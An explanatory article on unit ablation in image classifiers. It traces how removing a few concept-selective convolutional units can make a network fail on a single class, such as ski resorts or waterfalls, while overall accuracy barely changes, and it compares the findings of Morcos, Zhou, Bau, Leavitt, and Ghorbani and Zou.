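# How removing a few concept-selective units breaks single classes in image classifiers

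## What is a concept-selective unit, and how is one removed?

Unit ablation is a method for studying trained neural networks. Researchers hold the output of one or a few of a network's internal components, called units, at a constant value (usually zero), leave everything else unchanged, and measure how the network's behaviour changes. In image classifiers the damage is often very uneven, with the network failing on one kind of picture but labelling most others about as well as before. For example, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ablated 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a classifier. Its recognition of ski resorts fell close to chance, while its accuracy over all 365 types of scene hardly changed.

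Results like this can help locate the evidence a network uses to recognize a class. Some of that evidence may be spurious, such as a background that happened to appear with the label in the training images, and these results can also help show whether a few components carry it.

### From a picture to a label

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "bedroom" or "runway". The classifiers in these experiments are convolutional neural networks, which process a picture in a series of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. Each filter slides across the layer's input, and at each position it multiplies the input values under it by its weights and adds up the products. A rectifier then turns any negative sum into zero. The resulting grid of non-negative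 numbers is the filter's activation map, which has high values wherever the input contains the pattern that the weights fit.

In a convolutional layer, a unit is one channel, meaning one filter and the map it produces. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, has no spatial positions, so a unit there is a single neuron that produces one number. Papers in this field also call a unit a "filter", "feature map" or "neuron".

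VGG-16, the network in the ski resort experiment, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*). Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The convolutional layers are arranged in groups, and the layers in the first group have 64 units each. Between groups, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 window, which halves the height and width of the grid, while the number of units per layer doubles until it reaches 512. In the last group the maps measure only 14 by 14, so each position summarises a large patch of the picture. Next come two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each, then a final layer with one unit per class, which outputs the class scores. The softmax function rescales these scores to positive numbers that add up to one, and the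 classifier picks the class with the highest score.

The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a change inside the network alters its answer for a picture only if a different class ends up with the highest score. If "ski resort" scores far above every other class, its score can fall a good deal without changing the label.

What a unit responds to is a by-product of training, and nobody chooses it in advance. Training starts from largely random weights and adjusts them step by step so that the right labels score higher on the training pictures.

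### The networks and the picture collections

Besides VGG-16, two other families of network recur in the ablation literature. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and about 60 million parameters. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced ResNet, in versions of 18 to 152 layers. Its layers come in blocks of two or three, and a skip connection adds each block's input to the block's output. (He and colleagues call these links "shortcut connections", which has nothing to do with shortcuts in the sense of misleading cues.)

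ResNet also ends differently. It averages each of its final maps to one number and computes the class scores from those averages in a single step. If $\bar a_k$ is the average of unit $k$'s map, $w_{c,k}$ the weight that links unit $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ a constant, the score of class $c$ is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\bar a_k .$$

Setting unit $k$ to zero therefore subtracts exactly $w_{c,k}\,\bar a_k$ from the score of each class $c$. Removing a few units will hurt accuracy on a class if its score depends mostly on their large terms in this sum, but not if the score is spread over many moderate terms. In AlexNet and VGG-16, two more layers with rectifiers come between the last maps and the scores, so the effect of removing one unit depends on the activations of the others.

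The pictures come mostly from two collections. One is ImageNet, which covers objects. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition around it, which began in 2010. The competition's classification set has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 object classes, and 50,000 validation pictures, 50 per class, for checking the trained network.

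Places365 is a dataset of scene pictures. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, collected candidate pictures from online image searches and paid workers to confirm that each one showed the scene in question. The standard version has 1.8 million training pictures in 365 classes, with 3,068 to 5,000 pictures per class. Each label describes the whole picture, so a photograph may be labeled "bedroom" without anything in the training data marking the bed. Scenes of different classes can also look alike (a field with trees at its edge may look like a forest), which lowers accuracy. VGG-16 labels 53.3% of the validation pictures correctly, compared with 0.27% for random guessing.

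Papers report different numbers of validation pictures per class for Places365. Zhou and colleagues give 50 in their 2016 description of the collection, Bau and colleagues report 100 in their 2020 study, and other work reports 200. One picture therefore changes a class's accuracy by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, depending on the count, and smaller changes can't be measured.

### Putting a name to a unit

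A concept-selective unit is a unit that responds mainly to one thing people have a name for, such as snow or beds. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a systematic way to find such units. The procedure tests each unit as a crude detector for every concept in a long list and identifies the concept the unit detects best. The 2020 study used a revised version, described below.

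The researchers feed the network pictures that it did not train on and record the unit's activation map for each. They enlarge each map by smooth (bilinear) interpolation so that they can lay it over the picture. They then find the unit's threshold $t_u$, the value that its activation exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all pictures. The unit counts as active wherever its activation exceeds $t_u$. Each unit has its own threshold, which makes units with generally large activations comparable with units whose activations are small.

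Next they need to know where each concept appears. A separate segmentation network, trained for the purpose, marks which positions in a picture belong to a given object, object part, material or colour. This gives a yes-or-no mask for each of 1,825 concepts. The score for unit $u$ and concept $c$ is the intersection over union, or IoU, of active region and mask:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P\big[\,s_c(x,p)\ \text{and}\ a_u(x,p) > t_u\,\big]}{P\big[\,s_c(x,p)\ \text{or}\ a_u(x,p) > t_u\,\big]}$$

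Here $a_u(x,p)$ is the unit's activation at position $p$ of picture $x$, $s_c(x,p)$ is true where the mask marks the concept, and $P$ is the share of all positions in all pictures for which the condition holds. IoU is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no overlap. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, and the researchers count it as a match only if that IoU is at least 4%.

That cut-off is lenient. If snow covers 1% of all positions, the same share as the unit's active region, an IoU of 4% requires only about 8% of the active region to fall on snow. This is still roughly eight times the overlap expected by chance, so a match is evidence of a real association, but it does not mean that the unit responds only to snow. The formula also penalizes very common concepts. A unit is active at 1% of positions by construction, so its IoU with a concept that fills more than a quarter of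 all positions can never reach 4%, however closely the unit follows that concept.

The 2017 version instead used the top 0.5% of activations and took its masks from pictures that people had annotated by hand. Switching to a segmentation network lets researchers dissect a unit on any pictures, but the reference masks are less reliable, since the network's mean IoU on objects is 23.4%. In both versions, a unit that responds to something missing from the list of concepts will look uninterpretable.

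Bau and colleagues dissected all 512 units of conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, in a network trained on Places365. They found units matching 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, with some concepts matched by several units. Unit 150 matched "airplane", with an IoU of 9.0%. None of the 365 training labels is "airplane". Five relate to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but pictures in those classes do not always show a plane. A test on ImageNet, whose pictures the network had never processed, supports the label better than the 9% overlap does. A simple cut-off on the unit's peak activation separated the classes "airliner" and "warplane" from the other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

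In the 2017 study, paid raters judged whether such labels were good descriptions. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters had found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. The automatic labels did worse in lower layers, where units respond to colours and textures.

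Named concepts line up with individual units far more than with arbitrary mixtures of units. A layer outputs a list of numbers at each position, one per unit, so one could also study weighted mixtures of them. In 2017, Bau and colleagues compared the two by randomly rotating the space of the 256 units in an AlexNet layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer holds the same information, and a network that undoes the rotation in the next step gives the same answers, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Individual units therefore give the experimenter something definite to remove, though this result doesn't show whether the network's answers depend on them.

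### Class selectivity

Many ablation studies use a simpler measure that needs no masks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed it from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over its whole map, then over all test pictures of each output class, and compute

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

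where $\mu_{\max}$ is the mean activation for the class to which the unit responds most strongly and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to a single class only. A unit with a mean of 3 for bedrooms and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

A concept label names something visible in part of a picture, whereas class selectivity concerns the network's output classes. A unit that responds to trees may match its concept closely and still have a modest selectivity index, because trees appear in dozens of outdoor scenes. Another unit may respond almost exclusively to one class without matching any concept on the list. Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity only for classes, not for features, and that a unit with a little information about every class would score low on the index.

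The index also depends on the number of classes. A unit that responds equally to five classes and not at all to the rest scores 0.38 if there are ten classes, but 0.98 if there are 365, because its average response to the other 364 classes is close to zero. A high index on Places365 therefore does not mean that a unit responds to only one class.

### Removing a unit

Here, ablating a unit means fixing its output to a constant, usually zero, for every picture and at every position, and then running the network without retraining it. Engineers who delete units to save computation typically train the smaller network further, and it can then recover most of its accuracy. Accuracy after retraining therefore shows what a network could do without the unit, rather than how much the original network relied on it.

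There is more than one way to remove a unit. Morcos and colleagues clamp its activation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, set its weights and bias (a constant added to the weighted sum) to zero, which has the same effect in a network without skip connections. In a ResNet, zeroing a filter inside a block does not remove what the skip connection adds to the same channel, so the channel may still carry a signal.

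The constant that replaces a unit's activation doesn't have to be zero. The main alternative is the unit's mean activation over many pictures. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, state the general requirement that the replacement value must contain no information about the picture being classified. Zero and the mean both meet this requirement, but the choice between them can change how much damage an experimenter measures.

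### Accuracy, and what counts as a shortcut

Overall accuracy is the share of all test pictures that the network labels correctly. Class accuracy is the same share within one class: of the bedroom pictures, how many does the network call "bedroom"? If there are $K$ classes with equally many test pictures, as in ImageNet and Places365, overall accuracy is the plain average of the class accuracies,

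$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} A_c ,$$

and the drop in overall accuracy after an ablation is the average of the drops in the single classes, some of which may be gains.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can do well at recognising cows by responding to grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites work in which classifiers failed on cows in unexpected places such as a beach. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder conditions. Benchmarks miss the problem because researchers usually split one collection of pictures at random into training and test sets, so the test cows are on grass too. Exposing the shortcut takes pictures that contain the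 class without the cue or the cue without the class, such as a cow on sand or a meadow without a cow.

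## Why did removing selective units look harmless at first?

In 2018, two research groups removed single units from image classifiers and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity hardly predicts how much accuracy the network loses without it, and suggested that selective units might even do harm. A few months later, Zhou and colleagues found that removing one unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 percentage points. The main difference is that Morcos and colleagues averaged the damage over all test pictures, whereas Zhou and colleagues also measured it for each class.

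### Selectivity and average damage

Morcos and colleagues studied selective units while asking why some networks do well on new pictures and others only memorise the training set. They made networks memorise by shuffling some of the training labels, which left no pattern to learn for those pictures. When they removed units in random order, these networks lost accuracy on their training pictures sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood the removals better than the five that did worst.

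Batch normalization, a training technique that rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread, made networks more robust to unit removal and their units less class-selective. Researchers had searched networks for units that respond to one class or one kind of object, often assuming that such units contribute much to the network's performance. These results fit poorly with that assumption.

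To test the assumption, Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time in three networks. The smallest was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 units each, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The other two were an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures in ten classes, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They set each unit's output to zero because setting it to the unit's average did more damage in a comparison on CIFAR-10.

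Their measure of damage was the rise in test loss. Loss is the number that training tries to push down. For a classifier it is normally

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i ,$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures and $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to the right label of picture $i$. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the picture's contribution to the sum rises from about 0.11 to 0.69, even if the network still picks the right label. Loss therefore registers changes that accuracy misses. Like overall accuracy, though, it is an average over all the test pictures.

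Morcos and colleagues then compared each unit's selectivity with the damage from removing it, using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree. It is 1 if ranking the units by selectivity and by damage gives the same order, −1 if one order is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

In the MNIST network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of removing it was 0.095, close to zero, and many highly selective units had minimal impact when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. The ImageNet network showed no relationship. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the CIFAR-10 correlation for each layer separately, early layers accounted for nearly all of the negative relationship, and later layers showed none.

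Mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, was also generally a poor predictor of damage when it replaced the selectivity index in the analysis. Another check compared selectivity with the L1 norm of each unit's weights (the sum of their absolute values), which engineers use to decide which units to delete from a network. If selectivity marked important units, more selective units should have larger norms. In the ImageNet network the two were unrelated, and in the CIFAR-10 network the more selective units tended to have smaller norms.

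Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance, and that highly selective units "may actually be harmful" to performance. The ablations are weak evidence of harm. A negative correlation between selectivity and ablation impact means that removing selective units raises the loss less than removing other units does, whereas removing harmful units should lower it.

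Morcos and colleagues also warned that studying highly selective units to understand networks may mislead researchers. But they had measured selectivity only for classes, and said they did not know whether their results would carry over to units selective for a feature, such as beds.

### Comparing units in different layers

Some of the negative correlation probably comes from comparing units from different layers. In all three networks, removing a unit from an early layer did more damage than removing one from a late layer. Morcos and colleagues also found that selectivity increased with depth in both the CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet network. Selective units can therefore look unimportant just because most of them are in late layers.

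A made-up example with four units shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them raises the loss by 5% and 6%. Two units in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them raises the loss by 1% and 2%. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit raises the loss more, yet Spearman's correlation between selectivity and the increase in loss over all four units is −0.6.

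Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) used it to reinterpret the results of Morcos and colleagues. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 different initialisations for each. They ranked the neurons by mutual information or by their own selectivity measure, removed them in order of rank and recorded the classification error.

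When Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons of all layers together, they found, as Morcos and colleagues had, that selectivity and mutual information were poor predictors of importance. In the MNIST networks, removing the neurons with the least information about the class did more damage than removing neurons at random. Most of those neurons were in the first layer, which extracts general features that the next layer depends on. When they ranked each layer separately, removing a layer's most informative or most selective neurons usually did the most damage in networks that use rectifiers.

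But depth can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also looked within layers and found a negative relationship in the early ones and none in the later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it. So how much selective units matter may depend on how the network was trained.

### Damage to single classes

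Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet from scratch on ImageNet and on Places365, and again removed one unit at a time. They recorded the change in overall accuracy, as earlier work had done, but also the change for each class. They summarised a unit's effect by its largest accuracy drop in any class, which they call the max class accuracy drop.

The main example is unit 115 in conv5, the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places365. This unit responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, which on its own would suggest that the unit hardly matters. But accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

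The unit that responds to waterfalls is a more extreme case. Removing it caused the 50-point fall for waterfalls and hurt the classes "fountain" and "hot spring". In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, one unit responds to trade signs on a white background, and removing it did the most damage to the classes for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These objects have little in common except that they often carry lettering. The damage here seems to follow a visible feature shared by several classes, which a measure of selectivity for one class would describe badly.

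Zhou and colleagues picked these units as illustrations, but large falls in single classes were common. More than half of the 256 units in conv5 cost at least one class over 10 points when removed. With 200 validation pictures per class, that is a net loss of more than 20 correct answers. The fall in overall accuracy stayed below one point for every unit they plotted from three of the network's convolutional layers. A few classes gained slightly from each removal, and Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful link between those classes and the removed unit. (The worst-class figure overstates the damage somewhat, since the largest of 365 measurements will pick up some chance variation.)

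They then compared these falls with several properties of the units, again using Spearman's correlation. Zhou and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy as a negative number, so a 23-point fall counts as −23. A negative correlation between selectivity and this number therefore means that removing more selective units does more damage. Morcos and colleagues recorded damage as a rise in loss, so their signs have the opposite meaning.

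| Study and network | Damage recorded as | Correlation with class selectivity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues, MNIST | rise in average loss (positive) | 0.095 | almost no relationship |
| Morcos and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | rise in average loss (positive) | −0.428 | selective units do less damage |
| Morcos and colleagues, ImageNet | rise in average loss (positive) | no relationship | selectivity doesn't predict damage |
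| Zhou and colleagues, Places365 | change in overall accuracy (negative) | positive | selective units do less damage |
| Zhou and colleagues, Places365 | change in the worst class's accuracy (negative) | about −0.22 | selective units do more damage |

Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding for overall accuracy, but the relationship reversed for the worst-hit class, whose accuracy fell more when the removed unit was more selective.

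Zhou and colleagues call the reversed correlation particularly strong compared with those of other properties, and describe selectivity as a reasonably good predictor of class damage. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) give the figure of about −0.22 in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a review by two members of the original group and a neuroscientist. They call the correlation "significant but relatively weak", and note that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes while many were unimportant. Barrett and Morcos had a stake in the dispute, but their description is fair. A rank correlation of this size leaves about 95% of the variation in the ranks unexplained, so high selectivity alone is a poor reason to expect that removing a given unit will ruin a class.

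Zhou and colleagues also plotted all the units of their AlexNet together, so differences between layers may have influenced both of their correlations, as such differences did in the earlier study.

Zhou and colleagues also tested properties other than selectivity. The correlation between a unit's activation and the probability the network gives to a class was about as informative as selectivity. Greater overlap with a named concept, measured by IoU, was also associated with more damage to the worst-hit class, but less strongly. They take this to mean that units matching a concept spread their contribution over many classes. The L1 norm of a unit's weights was the only property associated with more damage on both measures, so units with large weights tend to matter regardless of what they respond to.

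### Can both results be right?

Zhou and colleagues argued that their results were compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, and on their own network they are. A fall of 50 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. In ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the same fall would lower it by 0.05 points. Averaging the loss over all classes makes the damage look small in much the same way. An experimenter who looks only at averages will therefore rank a unit that is vital for recognizing waterfalls below one whose removal slightly lowers accuracy in every class.

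This explanation works less well for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes. A 50-point fall in one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, and Morcos and colleagues would probably have noticed it. If removing selective units did little damage on average in these networks, few of those units can have been vital to a class. Single units in a small network can still matter more to some classes than to others. Amjad and colleagues report that Meyes and colleagues found some neurons in a two-layer MNIST network that strongly affected overall accuracy, and others that had a smaller effect, limited to certain digits.

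The networks also differed. The convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization, while the basic AlexNet of Zhou and colleagues did not, and adding it reduced the damage that removing single units did to single classes. Neither group applied the worst-class measure to the networks in which selectivity had seemed not to matter. So the work of Zhou and colleagues shows that average damage can hide severe damage to one class, but not that this happened in each of the three earlier networks.

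The selectivity index itself is another problem. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared it with other measures in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained...*, using about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet and 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. They asked how well each unit would detect the class it was most selective for if one set a threshold on its activation. A good detector is active for most pictures of the class (a high hit rate) and rarely active for others (a low false-alarm rate).

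The index that Morcos and colleagues used gave misleadingly high scores. The units with the highest scores missed many pictures of their class, responded to many pictures of other classes, or both. Gale and colleagues found the same weakness in units that earlier work had described as object detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (another image classifier). They concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

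Even if the index gives high scores to many units that are poor at picking out a class, that doesn't fully explain why it predicts class damage poorly, because a unit can be a bad detector of a class and still be necessary for classifying it. The bed unit would be a poor detector of bedrooms because it also responds to beds in hostels, but removing it lowered the network's accuracy on bedrooms by 15 points. Hit rates measure how well a unit's activation identifies a class by itself, so they can miss how the rest of the network uses that activation, which ablation tests.

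Class selectivity does not measure whether a unit responds to a particular feature. Zhou and colleagues partly filled this gap by including concept overlap among the properties they measured. Amjad and colleagues cite work by Ukita that tested a much simpler feature, the orientation of edges. Removing early-layer units that respond to one orientation reduced accuracy more than removing unselective ones, while removing units from deeper layers had little effect overall. Edges at any given angle appear in pictures of almost every class, so class selectivity would understate the importance of units that respond to them.

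Later ablations also gave mixed results. *Much Easier Said Than Done* used linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations) to identify highly selective units. Removing these units reduced performance only slightly, and only in some cases.

### Does a network need selective units?

Ablation can show how much a finished network relies on a unit, but not whether training had to produce such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training itself. They trained networks to minimise

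$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity index averaged over the units of each layer and then over the layers, and $\alpha$ is a number that the experimenter chooses. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers with a penalty that discouraged selectivity. This raised test accuracy by over 2% in an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only about 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked whether the penalty had just moved selectivity from single units into mixtures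 of units, and found that it had suppressed selectivity more generally.

This is better evidence that selectivity can be harmful than the 2018 ablations were, but it is still compatible with the bed unit result. A network trained without the penalty may come to depend on the selective units it develops, even if different training would have produced an equally accurate network without them. Anyone asking whether a classifier will fail on bedrooms needs to know about that particular network.

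Leavitt and Morcos also criticised the method that both groups had used in 2018. If several units carry the same information, removing any one of them has little effect, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the information doesn't matter. Their second paper that year, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, described a more demanding test. Researchers should remove units selective for a feature such as curves, and check whether accuracy falls on pictures that contain it, such as those of round objects, in proportion to the units' selectivity. They should also remove mixtures of units that represent the same feature, and compare the damage.

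This test checks for damage where the removed feature occurs, much as Zhou and colleagues had done for single classes. It also accounts for evidence that several units share, which removing one unit at a time can miss. Zhou and colleagues had partly addressed this by removing groups of units chosen to hurt one class, and the class's accuracy kept falling as the group grew.

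## How many units must be removed before one class fails?

Removing 10 to 20 well-chosen units from the last convolutional layer is usually enough to make an image classifier fail on one class. This range comes from two networks trained on Places365. For a third network, trained on ImageNet, the range was 10 to 40. In newer kinds of network, the counts range from a single learned feature to thousands of neurons, mostly because researchers count different things and choose them in different ways.

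All of these counts are upper limits. Finding the smallest set of units whose loss ruins a class would require trying every possible set, and a layer of 512 units has about 2.8 billion sets of four and more than $10^{35}$ sets of 20. Researchers instead choose units by a rule, and a better rule might find a smaller set that does the same damage.

### Removing units one after another

For each of the 365 classes in Places365, Zhou and colleagues ran a separate greedy search over the 256 conv5 units of their AlexNet. They first removed the unit whose loss lowered the class's accuracy most. They then tested the remaining 255, removed the one that caused the largest further drop in accuracy, and continued in the same way.

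On average, a class lost about 28 points of accuracy after five units were removed and more than 40 points after ten. The network's average class accuracy is 50.6%, so these losses leave about 23% and 10%. In the classes that Zhou and colleagues plotted individually, accuracy fell very low after 10 to 15 removals. Removing randomly chosen units hardly changed accuracy, so the damage depends on which of the 256 units are removed.

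The search probably overstates the damage a little, because Zhou and colleagues don't describe using separate images to choose the units and to measure the effect. Each step picks the unit with the largest of about 250 measured drops, and that drop will be partly luck, as will their worst-class figures. Chance can't produce a 40-point drop, but it may account for a few of those points.

### Ski resorts without 20 units

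Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing units on training pictures and measuring the damage on validation pictures. They worked on conv5_3, the VGG-16 layer they had dissected. For each class, they set each of the layer's 512 units to zero in turn and ranked the units by how much worse the network became at recognising the class. They then removed the top units of a ranking together and measured the combined effect.

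Recognition of a class was measured as balanced accuracy, the average of the network's accuracy on images of that class and its accuracy on all other images. Random guessing scores 50%, and so does a network that never gives the label, so a drop in balanced accuracy can mean a drop about twice as large in accuracy on the class's own images.

The main example is the class "ski resort". The four units that mattered most to it had the concept labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing these four lowered balanced accuracy for the class from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance, while overall accuracy on all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Class collapse here means that accuracy on one class falls to near chance while overall accuracy stays about the same.

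Bau and colleagues repeated the ski resort experiment for every class, each time removing the 20 units that ranked highest for that class. Balanced accuracy fell to 53.0% on average.

Most of the 20 units also matter to other classes. If each of 365 classes has its own top 20, the lists have 7,300 entries drawn from only 512 units, so a unit appears in about 14 lists on average. Accuracy on ski resorts therefore collapses because of the particular combination of units removed. Bau and colleagues found that different combinations of units support each class.

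### Keeping only 20 units

The collapse shows only that these units are necessary. Bau and colleagues tested whether they are also sufficient by removing the other 492 units of conv5_3 and keeping only the 20 most important for recognizing ski resorts. Balanced accuracy on ski resorts fell by 3.7 points, to 77.7%. Across all 365 classes, keeping only the 20 most important units for each class lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. Removing only the least important units could improve accuracy on a class.

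Overall accuracy in the ski resort test fell to 2.1%, compared with 0.27% for guessing. A network with only the ski resort units can still tell ski resorts from a mixture of other scenes, but it can't name most of those scenes. Separating ski resorts from that mixture is much easier than choosing "ski resort" from 365 labels, so the 77.7% doesn't mean that 20 units do everything the full layer did for the class.

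Another experiment in the same study supports the importance of these units without removing any. Bau and colleagues used an adversarial attack, which changes a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice but makes the network give a chosen wrong label. In one case, the attack made the network label a ski resort a "bedroom". Activations fell in the units for snow, mountain, house and tree, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas, none of which were in the picture. Over more than 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were those that ranked highest for the true class and for the false one. Because the attack doesn't use the ranking, this is fairly independent evidence that the ranking found units the classifier depends on.

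### Dividing the credit among filters

Bau and colleagues ranked units by the damage from removing each one alone, which can miss evidence shared by several units. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, accounted for this by ranking units with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its players.

Here the players are the network's filters, and the winnings are its performance. Let $N$ be the set of all filters, and $V(S)$ the network's performance when only the filters in the set $S$ are working. The value of filter $i$ is its average contribution to sets of other filters:

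$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

The difference in the numerator is what the filter adds to the set $S$. The denominator is the number of sets of that size, so every size gets the same weight.

Suppose a network has two filters that both detect snow. It recognises 60% of ski resorts if at least one filter works, and none if both are removed. Removing either filter alone doesn't lower accuracy, so a ranking based on single removals gives both a score of zero. In the Shapley calculation, the first filter adds 60 points to the empty set and nothing to the set that already contains the second, so its value is the average, (60 + 0)/2 = 30. The second filter also gets 30, and the two values add up to the full 60 points.

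Ghorbani and Zou chose this formula because it is the only one that divides the network's whole performance among its filters and meets three conditions. A filter that never changes the performance gets a value of zero, interchangeable filters get equal values, and if the performance is the sum of two measures, each filter's value is the sum of its values for those measures.

An exact calculation is impossible for a large network because each additional filter doubles the number of sets. Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters before its final layer. They estimated the values by removing filters one by one in a random order, recording the drop in performance at each step, and averaging over many such orders. Removing about 10% of the filters at random breaks this network, so once performance had fallen below a threshold, they counted the remaining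 contributions as zero. They also stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. Even with these shortcuts, ranking the filters by their value for overall accuracy took 21 hours on 100 machines.

Because of the cut-off, the estimates mostly describe what a filter adds while about 90% or more of the network is still working. This makes them suitable for finding the few filters that an intact network depends on.

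Ghorbani and Zou replaced a removed filter's output with its mean over the validation images, so that the average signal to the next layer stayed the same. Zhou et al. and Bau et al. had set the output to zero.

### Carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells

To find the filters that matter to one class, Ghorbani and Zou used the class's recall, which is the same as class accuracy, as the performance $V$. For the four ImageNet classes they report (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing a class's top 40 filters sharply reduced its recall and left overall accuracy intact. Carousel recall was 20% after 10 removals and 8% after 20.

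Ghorbani and Zou's overall accuracy stayed intact partly because of their method. Before ranking filters for a class, they excluded the 20% of filters (about 3,400) that contributed most to overall accuracy, so the other classes were likely to survive the loss of the remaining filters. Bau and colleagues did not exclude such filters, and their overall accuracy still fell by only 0.7 points when they removed the ski resort units. Their result is therefore better evidence that a class can collapse on its own, although they looked only at the last convolutional layer, and Ghorbani and Zou found that class-specific filters are more common in deeper layers.

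The carousel figures also come from few pictures. Ghorbani and Zou used 25 validation pictures per class for ranking and another 25 for testing, so a recall of 20% means five pictures classified correctly and 8% means two. With two correct out of 25, a 95% confidence interval for the true recall runs from about 1% to 26%. The class has clearly failed, but 25 pictures are too few to show whether this takes 10 filters or 20.

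The number of removals a class survives also depends on how researchers choose the units. Ghorbani and Zou compared their Shapley ranking with neuron conductance, an earlier method that scores neurons using gradients, the rates at which the output changes with small changes inside the network. Recall for carousels was 64% after they removed the top ten filters by conductance and 40% after the top 20. A researcher using conductance would conclude that carousels depend on more than 20 filters, while one using Shapley values would put the number at about ten. In all four classes, the Shapley ranking also did more damage than rankings by the size of a filter's weights, the strength of its response, or the effect of removing it alone.

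### A few filters that every class needs

Ghorbani and Zou found that overall accuracy also depends on a small number of filters. This time they ranked all the filters by their contribution to overall accuracy, using 25,000 of ImageNet's validation images, and tested the effect of removing them on the other 25,000. Removing the top ten filters lowered overall accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. With the top 30 removed, the network did no better than guessing. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

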